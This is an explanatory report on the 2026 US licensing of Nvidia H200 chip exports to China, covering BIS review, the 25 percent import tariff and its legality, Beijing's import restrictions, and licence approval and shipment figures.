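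Teter seems to have had unusually good access to the government. Sources told CBS News that he spoke several times a day with officials, including Lutnick. He also helped direct a nearly $10.5 million lobbying effort by the Semiconductor Industry Association to preserve technology sales to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026).

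### Reports of pressure to approve

In November, three people familiar with the matter said that Kessler had pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Two of them said that in some cases he had told staff to approve exports despite objections from other departments, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc notes that her outlet, TNW, had not verified the report, and her article includes no reply from the Commerce Department.

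Anonymous sources may have their own motives, and staff who opposed the sales would have reason to describe firm management as pressure. But the account fits earlier reports that Kessler was reviewing every AI chip application himself, and Teter's description of how closely Kessler worked with Nvidia on the conditions.

The procedure allows a licence to be approved over another department's objection if the chair of the first interagency committee sides with BIS. The objecting department can then appeal, all the way up to the president. In this case the president had already announced that he wanted the sales to go ahead, so officials at the Pentagon or the State Department may have seen little point in appealing.

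Pressure on officials affects the quality of the review more than its legality. Case-by-case review is stricter than automatic approval only if officials have time to examine each buyer and are free to refuse a licence. If Kessler did tell them what to decide, his assurance to Congress that BIS considered each application separately would be only technically true.

### Whether BIS can enforce the conditions

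BIS said it would "routinely confirm" the accuracy of exporters' certifications by any method it considers appropriate. But the inspections Kessler described in July need the Chinese government's cooperation, and inspectors can count the chips in a data center more easily than they can find out who is using them remotely.

Finer also warned that the rule would create a lot of work for the Commerce Department. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year and put the additional paperwork at just 28.3 hours for all applicants combined. That estimate can't include much of the work of documenting foundry capacity or investigating a cloud company's customers. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, warned exporters about the added compliance burden and the risks of making the certifications. Exporters can face penalties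 for making false statements to BIS, so they have a reason to be careful even when nobody is likely to inspect the buyer.

That incentive works only if the exporter employs people to check whether its statements are true. Gregory Meeks concluded from Teter's interview that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of complying with export controls. Mast compared its controls to those of a company that makes chips for video games, according to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). The House committee reported that Teter also indicated that in 2025 he might not have regarded a failure to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwells as a sign of smuggling. The interview was mainly about suspected diversion through Southeast Asia, not licensed sales to China, but BIS relies on Nvidia's certifications for most of what it knows about H200 buyers.

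The administration has mostly answered its critics by defending the sales themselves. When BIS announced the rule, Kessler said that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that the sales would discourage Huawei and other Chinese companies from catching up. Neither argument is about whether BIS can detect a buyer breaking the conditions. The White House and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond when Reuters asked them in January about the criticism.

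Kessler's promise of inspections and audits comes closest to a direct reply. He could also point to the applicants that BIS rejected. In November, after the House committee released the licence records, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said chip exports to China needed no further restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

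## How the US government takes 25 percent of each sale

The US government collects its share of H200 sales as an import tariff. It charges 25 percent of a chip's value when the chip enters the United States for the laboratory test that BIS requires. Trump had promised 25 percent of the sales, which could be a much larger amount.

HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*, citing Reuters, describes the route. With the customs rules added, it works like this:

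1. TSMC manufactures the chip in Taiwan.
2. An importer brings it into the United States, declares its value to customs and owes 25 percent of that value.
3. A laboratory carries out the required test.
4. The exporter ships it to the Chinese buyer named in the licence.

American importers can normally reclaim most of the duty on goods they later export, a refund known as drawback. Trump ruled this out for the chips because Nvidia could otherwise have recovered nearly all of the duty once it exported them.

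Companies can also avoid duty by keeping goods in a foreign trade zone, a site in the United States that counts as foreign territory for tariff purposes, and exporting them from there. The tariff applies only when chips formally enter the domestic market, so on the wording alone, a laboratory inside a zone might test H200s duty-free. The government could prevent this through the licences, and Nvidia has told investors to expect the tariff on any H200 it sells under a licence.

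### The January proclamation

Trump imposed the tariff through Proclamation 11002, which he signed on 14 January 2026. The tariff took effect the next day, together with the new licensing policy. He relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of a product if the commerce secretary finds that they threaten national security. The Commerce Department had opened its investigation of semiconductors on 16 April 2025 and sent Trump its report on 22 December, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. By then Trump had announced the 25 percent charge.

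The department found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it needs, according to the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It recommended an immediate tariff on "a very narrow category" of chips, and trade negotiations followed by broad tariffs.

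The category is narrow indeed. It uses the same two measures as the licensing rule, TPP and memory bandwidth, but sets a minimum as well as a maximum for each:

| TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 (15,832 and 4,800) |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X (20,918 and 6,000) |

These ranges were evidently set to fit the two products. The tariff excludes the H20, which is too slow, and the B200, which is too fast. It also excludes the H100 because its memory is slower than the H200's, although the chip is below both of BIS's ceilings. If BIS licensed an H100 for China, Nvidia would owe nothing at the border. The tariff does cover boards and servers that contain a listed chip, and the duty applies to the value of the whole product.

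Most American users are exempt from the tariff. It does not apply to chips for US data centers, research and development, startups, repairs, the public sector, or consumer and civil industrial uses outside data centers, and the commerce secretary can add more exemptions. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes it as a tariff on chips "not intended for use in the United States".

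The exemption for data centers covers only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. An established company that put H200s in a 20-megawatt data center would seem to owe the duty unless another exemption applied. This limit helps the government in court because it can argue that the tariff isn't just a charge on exports to China.

### From a share of revenue to a tariff

The government made an earlier, simpler deal in August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and the MI308 in China in return for export licenses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal "the model and the beta test" and said other industries might follow, according to Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the Commerce Department was still working out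 the legal details days after the announcement.

| | H20 arrangement, August 2025 | H200 tariff, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 15 percent of revenue from China | 25 percent of value at import |
| Legal form | Agreement with the companies, with no published regulation | Presidential proclamation under Section 232 |
| Route | From Taiwan to China | From Taiwan to China through the United States |

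The H20 arrangement can't have raised much, since 15 percent of Nvidia's roughly $60 million in licensed H20 sales is $9 million.

The publisher Tax Notes said in a podcast that the deal worked like an export tax, which the Constitution forbids. The Tax Policy Center, a research group, thought this was perhaps the main reason neither the companies nor the administration called it a tax. But the magazine Reason thought the deal might survive in court.

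The constitutional ban also seems to explain why the government used a tariff for the H200. heise online's *AI Chips for China*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had to present the 25 percent cut as an import duty to get around the ban. Using a tariff gave the government a statute to cite, which it had lacked for the H20.

It also removed one of the government's legal defences. The Constitution bans taxes on goods exported "from any State", and the H20s went to China from Taiwan, so officials could argue that the ban did not apply, though the Supreme Court has never directly decided the point. They can't argue this for H200s that leave for China from an American airport.

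### Whether the tariff is legal

The Constitution's Export Clause bans any "Tax or Duty" on exported goods. The Supreme Court has extended the ban to charges closely tied to exporting. It struck down taxes on exporters' shipping documents and marine insurance, but it allowed an ordinary income tax on a company that mainly exported, because other companies paid it too. A court would have to decide which of these taxes the H200 tariff resembles. The tariff is formally a tax on imports, but a China-bound H200 enters the United States only so that Nvidia can export it.

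The court has also allowed charges that pay for a government service. That exception probably doesn't cover this duty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a legal analysis for members of Congress. The duty rises with the chip's value, but a more expensive chip doesn't necessarily require more work from the government.

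A second objection is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues licences. The act bans any fee "in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. Customs officers collect the H200 money under a different law, and BIS's rule does not mention the charge. But "in connection with" is broad, and the Congressional Research Service noted that it might well cover a charge under another statute. The service found no court decision interpreting the ban.

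Critics also doubt that Section 232 allows the tariff. The law lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security, but these chips are imported because the government requires it. The tariff does not apply to most chips for American use, so it does little to reduce the dependence on foreign factories that the Commerce Department described.

The government has a reasonable reply to each objection. It can point out that the duty falls on imports, that some chips for American use may also be subject to it, and that Nvidia could avoid it by making its China-bound chips in the United States. The chance to avoid the duty would give Nvidia a reason to manufacture at home, which Section 232 is supposed to encourage. The Supreme Court accepted in 1976 that a president could charge import licence fees under Section 232. In February 2026 it rejected tariffs that Trump had based on an emergency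 powers law, and contrasted that law with Section 232, which does authorise duties.

Lawyers disagree about whether this is enough. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the government has merely moved collection of the fee from licensing to customs. She considers the tariff an illegal licence fee and a tax that only Congress could impose, but says only that it "may" violate the Export Clause. Dong works for an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, and wants somebody to sue. The Congressional Research Service set out both sides and called the outcome uncertain.

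Dong's argument about the licence fee looks the strongest, partly because Trump said of the H200 exports that "the United States is getting 25 percent of the chips" by dollar value, which sounds like a price for permission to export. But judges have traditionally given presidents some latitude on tariffs, and a 2024 Supreme Court decision has made it less clear how much they will still give.

### Who could sue

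A court can rule on these questions only if somebody with a right to sue brings a case. Nvidia is the obvious candidate because the tariff applies to its chips, but it has little reason to sue. If it won, the tariff would end, but the government could stop granting licences and Nvidia would lose the sales.

Dong suggests many other plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that might lose Chinese customers, American AI developers that compete with the buyers, and customers who face longer waits for Nvidia's chips. Their injuries come from the licences, not the tariff, so they would need to show that the licences depend on the tariff. Otherwise a judge might strike down only the tariff, which would make H200s cheaper to sell in China and leave these plaintiffs worse off. Dong relies on Trump's statements to argue that Trump would not have allowed the sales without the payments.

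States that tax Nvidia's profits might have a more direct claim. If Nvidia absorbs the duty, its taxable income falls, and so does the tax it owes to states such as California. A state would not have to object to the licences, but it would have to prove how much revenue it had lost.

Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware on the day Trump signed the proclamation. They alleged possible conflicts of interest and unlawful agreements with the White House and the Commerce Department, according to *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026). But they asked only for company records about the payments. The Congressional Research Service noted in March that they had not asked the court to cancel the arrangement.

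### What a chip owes

Suppose an importer declares an H200 at an illustrative price of $30,000. The 25 percent duty is $7,500. The importer must pay it to customs, but someone else may bear the cost. If Nvidia charges the Chinese buyer $30,000 and absorbs the duty, it keeps $22,500. If it raises the price to $37,500, the buyer bears the whole cost.

Nvidia warned that it might not be able to pass on "all or any" of the 15 percent charge on the H20 to customers, and Dong presumes the same of the charge on the H200. She also expects Chinese companies would almost certainly pay the extra to get the chips. Nvidia could be able to pass the charge on to some buyers but not others, depending on how badly each wants H200s and what it can buy instead.

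In November, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales, a quarter of which is $600 million. This is only a rough estimate of what the government collects, because the duty depends on the chips' value at import, not on Nvidia's revenue. Customs officials normally start from the price in a sale for export to the United States. For an H200 bound for China, that could be the price Nvidia paid its manufacturer, which would be much less than the Chinese buyer pays. If there was no such sale, officials use another measure, such as the value of similar goods or the cost of production.

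The estimate changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Value at import | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| The declared value equals Nvidia's revenue | $2.4 billion | $600 million |
| Nvidia passes on the duty and counts it as revenue | $1.92 billion | $480 million |
| The declared value is half of Nvidia's revenue | $1.2 billion | $300 million |

Nvidia's figure covers licensed Hopper products for data centers, so it could include products the tariff doesn't cover, such as H20s. The timing may differ too, because an importer owes the duty when a chip enters the United States, which can be months before Nvidia records a sale.

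An importer can owe duty on chips that never reach their buyers. Reuters reported that in early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. If those chips came through the United States under licence, the 25 percent duty was due on all of them, whether or not Beijing approved their import.

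## How China decides which chips come in

A US licence allows Nvidia to send H200s to a Chinese company, but the buyer also needs the Chinese government's consent to import them. For most of 2026, Beijing gave that consent rarely and for small quantities, which is the main reason so many licensed chips ended up in storage in Hong Kong.

China's process is much harder to follow than the American one. BIS published a rule listing conditions, but China has published nothing comparable for the H200, and companies have learned what they may buy mostly from private contact with officials. Four government bodies appear in the reports: the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet; the General Administration of Customs; the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). China publicly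 announced only the first of the decisions below.

| Date | Chinese body | Message to companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Cyberspace Administration | Nvidia must explain alleged security risks in the H20 | Official |
| Mid-January 2026 | Customs, and officials the reports do not name | H200s may not enter; buy them only if necessary | Anonymous |
| Late January 2026 | Not named | Three companies may buy H200s, on conditions still to be settled | Anonymous |
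| July 2026 | Not named | Some companies may buy a limited number if they justify it | Anonymous |
| August 2026 | NDRC, and regulators the reports do not name | Each purchase needs approval; most chips should stay outside the mainland | Anonymous |
| September 2026 | MIIT | Report any plans to buy a weaker Nvidia chip | Anonymous |

### From the summons to the customs ban

In July 2025 the Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia to discuss alleged tracking and remote-control risks in the H20, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*. Washington had just promised to license the H20 again after blocking it in April. The suspicion arose partly because some members of Congress wanted advanced chips to report their location so that BIS could catch smugglers. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. From around August, Beijing effectively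 blocked H20 sales, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*.

Trump's December announcement about the H200 forced Beijing to decide again, this time about a far better chip. Officials called an emergency meeting with China's biggest technology companies to ask how many they wanted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China*. That month, Reuters' sources said Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each, or about $54 billion, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

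On 13 January 2026, the day BIS released its new licensing rule, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. That week, customs authorities told customs agents, the firms that handle import paperwork, that the chip was not allowed into China. One person briefed on the matter told Reuters it was "basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reason and did not say how long the restriction would last. Reuters could not establish whether it applied to existing orders. The Information reported that the government would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as research with universities.

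Three people described the customs instruction to Reuters, but customs, MIIT and the NDRC did not respond to its questions. The account is still credible because no licensed H200s seem to have reached China for months afterwards. An unpublished instruction also suited a government that had not made up its mind, because it was enough to stop the chips at the border and officials could relax it without repealing anything.

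### Approvals that did not become orders

They seemed to relax it within two weeks. On 28 January four people told Reuters that China had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and that other companies were queuing for later approvals. But officials were still deciding the conditions. A fifth person said the terms were too restrictive and that customers were not yet placing orders, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*.

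One condition officials had discussed was that companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with their H200s. At a one-to-one ratio, a company that wanted 100,000 H200s would also have to pay for 100,000 Chinese chips, find the electricity to run them and adapt its software. The requirement would guarantee sales for Huawei and its domestic competitors, but it could make the H200 a poor bargain.

Jensen Huang was in China when Reuters reported the approvals, but after returning he said that Beijing had not decided, according to Tom's Hardware. Both accounts may be right, since the government could have agreed to the purchases in principle without settling the terms on which Nvidia could ship. In May Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that the company had still earned nothing from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would let any in, according to The Straits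 Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

On 8 July, six days before Kessler testified, The Information reported, citing two people, that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s. In *Game-changer?*, a South China Morning Post article, Feng (2026) cited a separate source who also said the government planned to allow limited purchases. Each company would have to state how many chips it needed and why a Chinese chip would not do. Officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and to prioritise Chinese processors for inference.

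The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips, which is under half of what three companies were reportedly cleared in January to buy and less than a tenth of the orders reported in December. Asked about the plan, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, neither confirmed nor denied it. He said China's position on US chip exports had been consistent and that China opposed the "politicisation" of technological and economic issues.

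### Chips that had to stay outside the mainland

The first sizeable deliveries followed within weeks. The Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported on 18 August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. A few other companies expected similar shipments soon, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

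The reports suggest that a purchase now worked roughly like this:

1. A buyer with US clearance orders H200s from Nvidia or from a partner that builds them into servers. Lenovo and other partners had told Chinese customers in August that they could resume ordering.
2. The buyer asks the NDRC for permission, explaining how many chips it needs and what for.
3. The NDRC decides each case separately.
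4. Customs lets an approved batch into the mainland. The buyer can send other chips to Hong Kong.

The last step had the most effect on the number of chips. The Financial Times put the US allowance at up to 100,000 H200s per company, although other reports give a limit of 75,000. Beijing wanted companies to keep most of these outside the mainland, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. If the limit is 100,000, ByteDance had brought 10,000 chips into the mainland and would have to keep most of the other 90,000 outside it.

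Hong Kong was the obvious place because its status differs under Chinese customs and US export rules. It has its own customs system, so a chip can arrive there without entering mainland China, but the US has treated it as part of China for export purposes since 2020. A data center in Malaysia would also keep the chips off the mainland, as Beijing wants, but it would conflict with the US restriction. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress in January that Chinese companies could import H200s only "for facilities in China".

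A company in Shenzhen could, in principle, keep its H200s in Hong Kong and use them over a network. That would suit training, which does not require instant responses to users, although Chinese restrictions on sending data out of the mainland might limit what the company could train on. The larger difficulty is housing and powering the chips. Now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚* reported that Hong Kong lacked enough data centers for large numbers of H200s and that there were concerns about its power supply. An H200 uses up to 700 watts, so if ten companies each kept 90,000 there, the chips alone could draw 630 megawatts. Cooling and other equipment would add considerably to that.

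Much of the allowance went into storage, which is why roughly 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November. Several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips by then, but Beijing had not approved imports in large volumes, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Stored chips go unused and lose value as Nvidia releases newer generations.

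### Why Beijing held back

Chinese officials have not published their reasons for restricting the H200, but protecting domestic chipmakers best explains what they reportedly told companies. Officials reportedly asked buyers to justify choosing Nvidia over a Chinese supplier, considered making them buy domestic chips as well, and tried to reserve inference for Chinese processors. Inference is an easier market than training for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers to serve, and winning it would give them revenue and experience while they worked on training chips. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that the July plan was probably a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the shortage of training chips and give domestic companies more time.

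The Hong Kong arrangement fits this explanation less well. An H200 in Hong Kong can do the same work for ByteDance as one in Guangzhou, so either could replace a purchase from Huawei. Keeping the chips outside the mainland protects Huawei mainly because Hong Kong has so little room for them.

A related motive is the fear that Chinese buyers will become dependent on Nvidia. AI developers write programs for Nvidia's software, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes time and money. The more H200s Chinese companies install, the more they have to lose if Washington cuts off the supply. Wei Shaojun, vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, warned companies in January to be cautious about ordering H200s. In an interview with Global Times, a state-run newspaper, he questioned the US government's "true strategic intent".

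Wei's advice served the industry he speaks for, which benefits when Chinese companies avoid Nvidia. But American officials had given him a good argument by reversing their policy on the H20 within months. David Sacks then argued that selling the H200 would discourage Huawei from catching up. Rich McCormick, a Republican congressman, welcomed the sales because they would help American technology to "continue to be the standard". A Chinese official who wanted a self-sufficient chip industry could take both statements as reasons to refuse the chips.

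Beijing has also cited cybersecurity concerns, which the American licensing conditions may have worsened. The conditions require the chips to be tested in a laboratory in the United States, and a Chinese regulator who already suspected hidden tracking might see that test as a chance to tamper with them.

Security concerns alone do not explain the decisions. The first companies reported to have received large batches were ByteDance and Tencent, whose services have enormous numbers of Chinese users. They would have been an odd choice if officials had believed that the H200 contained a serious means of remote control. Limiting the number of chips might still reduce the damage if they did turn out to contain one.

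The evidence that Beijing was bargaining is weaker. In January, Reuters' sources did not know whether the restrictions were meant to help domestic chipmakers or to gain leverage in talks with Washington. Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) interpreted the approvals later that month as a sign of warmer relations before a visit by Trump. It is unclear what Beijing would have asked for in return. Refusing a product the other side wants to sell can be a useful threat, but here it also deprived China's own AI companies of chips they badly wanted.

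### Demand and the domestic alternative

The prices show how badly Chinese buyers wanted H200s. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was offering a server with eight of them for more than 6 million yuan (roughly $850,000), about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. That is four times what eight chips would cost at the $27,000 each quoted in December. The server includes other expensive parts, and the restrictions made H200s scarce, but sellers could hardly have expected to triple the price if Chinese chips were an adequate substitute.

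Chinese chips had become credible competitors to the H20, but not to the H200. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, told the South China Morning Post that domestic chips were unlikely to fill China's computing gap in the near term. Supply was also a problem. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the previous year's output. That target was about equal to the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

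If Beijing had released the stockpile, AI companies would have gained a great deal of computing power at once, but Huawei might have lost many of its customers. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, argued in August that the chips had come too late for Nvidia because domestic products had already taken over the market. He may be right about sales, but Huawei's market share does not show which chips companies would prefer, because those that cannot import H200s have to buy something else.

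According to AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), MIIT asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies in September about their plans to buy another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 5500, which is designed for high-end professional computers. The article also said the government had signalled that it might allow some purchases. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the chips, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

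The RTX Pro 5500 complies with US export rules and is less powerful than the H200, which puts it closer to what Chinese manufacturers can already make. A purely protectionist government would therefore have more reason to block it than to block the H200. MIIT's request for purchase plans suggested that the shortage of computing power was starting to outweigh the wish to protect domestic suppliers, although the orders do not prove that Beijing will admit 3 million chips.

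### The summits

Trump and Xi held two summits in 2026 before Nvidia reported in November that it had stopped shipping, and neither produced a public agreement on H200 imports. Huang was a late addition to the American delegation at the first summit, in Beijing in May, which raised the question of whether his chips were on the agenda. The US trade representative said afterwards that the two sides had not discussed chip export controls, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

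Xi visited the White House on 24 September. The US and Chinese governments extended their trade truce by two months but left technology restrictions for the next round of talks, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). They also started a dialogue on AI, which CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described as a channel for discussing safety. Neither step gave any Chinese company permission to import chips. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) listed competition over technology among the questions the meeting left unresolved.

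Beijing loosened its restrictions in July and August, between the two summits, when Chinese AI companies were short of computing power. That shortage is enough to explain the change, though the summits may have had some indirect influence if Beijing wanted to improve the atmosphere before Xi's trip. If Beijing did intend the August deliveries as a gesture, it was a small one, and Beijing did not grant the large-scale approvals that would have mattered to Nvidia in September or October.

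A third meeting, in China, was due on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China*. Two days earlier Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Reuters reported that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's restrictions are a likely cause, since Nvidia had little reason to send more chips while hundreds of thousands were waiting in Hong Kong. If China decided to admit many H200s, it could start with those.

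## How many chips were approved, delivered and paid for

Reports on the H200 trade give totals from 20,000 to 3.4 million chips, largely because they count different things. Exporters asked BIS for permission to ship chips to China, BIS approved about a quarter of what they asked for, and the exporters then shipped part of that. Nvidia recorded revenue only on chips it had sold.

| Stage | Figure | Date or period |
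|---|---|---|
| Requested | 3,444,160 chips | December 2025 to 11 May 2026 |
| Approved by BIS | 879,868 chips | December 2025 to 11 May 2026 |
| Shipped | None | By 11 May 2026 |
| Shipped | "Very few" | By 14 July 2026 |
| Shipped | About 20,000 chips to two buyers | By 18 August 2026 |
| Recorded as revenue by Nvidia | $2.4 billion | 27 July to 25 October 2026 |

The requests and approvals include both Nvidia's and AMD's chips, but the revenue is Nvidia's alone. Revenue can also differ from the amount customers have paid so far, because a company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, even if the customer paid earlier or will pay later.

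### The licence records

The figures for requests and approvals come from a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released it on 19 November under the Export Control Reform Act. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), gives rounded totals of 3.4 million chips requested and more than 879,000 approved. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number of approvals.

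The approvals covered two products, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Neither the committee's announcement nor the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) breaks the total down by maker. Most of the chips were probably H200s. Reuters had reported in May that about ten Chinese companies could each buy up to 75,000 of them, or as many as 750,000 in total.

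The number of chips requested probably overstates how many Chinese companies wanted. *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, reports that the applications covered exports, re-exports and transfers within China. The same chip could therefore appear in one application to export it to a distributor and in another to transfer it to the final user. Buyers who expected BIS to cut their orders also had a reason to ask for more than they needed.

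Alibaba and its subsidiaries accounted for 948,950 of the chips requested, more than BIS approved for all of China. Those chips would have cost nearly $26 billion at $27,000 each, the price Reuters' sources quoted for orders in December. BIS approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba, about 8 percent of the request.

Caixin also lists requests of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These are the numbers that BIS approved, so either the three companies got everything they requested or Caixin listed approvals as requests. An automated news story, J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), describes an Nvidia application of 19 December 2025 to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. This is weak evidence that Tencent did not get everything it requested.

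The approval rate of about one in four is poor evidence of careful vetting. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought it showed that officials weren't approving everything "willy nilly", Inquisitr reported. But if BIS limited each buyer to 75,000 chips from each manufacturer, it could have approved every buyer and still turned down most of the chips. The number of buyers it refused would be better evidence. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that Congress had received information about denials as well as approvals.

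The committee also said that every application from Nvidia and AMD listed the risk of diversion as "low". Some of Nvidia's applications named Maginfra and New Matrix, the two firms the committee suspects of being fronts for smugglers. The New York Times reported in November that both had empty offices and links to companies under national security sanctions. Because the rating was the same for every buyer, it could not help officials decide which ones to investigate.

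### Approvals by buyer

The committee drew attention to four buyers on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies:

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approvals | On the Pentagon's list at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17% | Yes, since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% | No, added in June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% | No, added in June 2026 |
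| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% | Probably not |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | 69% | |

Tencent's total of 150,000 chips is twice the apparent limit for one buyer. Tencent may have had permission to buy 75,000 chips from each manufacturer, or BIS may have counted a subsidiary as a separate buyer. BYD was not on the Pentagon's January 2025 list, so the Pentagon probably added it in June with Alibaba and Baidu.

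Chris McGuire, a former US official who studies technology competition with China, told Reuters it was "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list. The four companies received 31 percent of the approvals, but the records don't show that any of those chips were sent. In addition, nearly half of the 272,000 chips were for companies that the Pentagon had not yet listed.

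McGuire's criticism is strongest for Tencent, which had been on the list for about a year when BIS started approving these sales. BIS has a partial defence for Alibaba and Baidu, which were not yet on the list. But the Defense Department can review licence applications, and by May it was weeks away from adding both companies to it. The department presumably had much of its evidence by then and could have shared it with BIS.

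By May, the US had also cleared ByteDance, the online retailer JD.com, and distributors including Lenovo and Foxconn to buy H200s, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. Approvals for distributors are harder to interpret because distributors normally resell the chips.

### No deliveries before the summer

On 24 February David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, had asked him how many the department had approved, Bloomberg reported.

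The next day Nvidia said it had a licence to export a small number of H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). The company had not yet sold any, did not know whether Beijing would let them in, and left Chinese data-center sales out of its forecast for the following quarter.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified in April that none of the chips had gone to China. His answers did not satisfy Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, who wrote to him in early May. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026) reported that Coons wanted separate figures for the H200s the department had licensed, the licences still to come and the chips shipped by 30 April. He asked for a reply within a week. BIS compiled its summary within that week, but the public did not see it until November.

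The summary supported what Peters and Lutnick had said. As of 11 May, BIS described the shipments as "approved, not shipped", according to the Washington Examiner. Three days later Reuters reported that no chips had reached any of the roughly ten approved buyers. Later that month Nvidia said it had still earned nothing from the H200 in China.

Caixin reported in a headline on 20 November that many of the approved chips had not shipped. That was correct for May, but it was easy to misunderstand when the records came out six months later, because it did not account for any chips exporters may have shipped over the summer and autumn.

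### The first large deliveries

Exporters made their first licensed deliveries between mid-May and 14 July, when Kessler told Congress about "very few shipments". Much larger batches followed, and by 18 August ByteDance and Tencent had each reportedly received about 10,000 chips. At $27,000 each, those 20,000 chips would have been worth about $540 million, nine times Nvidia's licensed H20 sales in its previous financial year.

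The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* noted that nobody had documented the US raising its limit for each buyer from 75,000 chips to the 100,000 reported by the Financial Times. Alibaba was approved for exactly 75,000 chips, which also supports the lower figure, at least for licences granted by 11 May.

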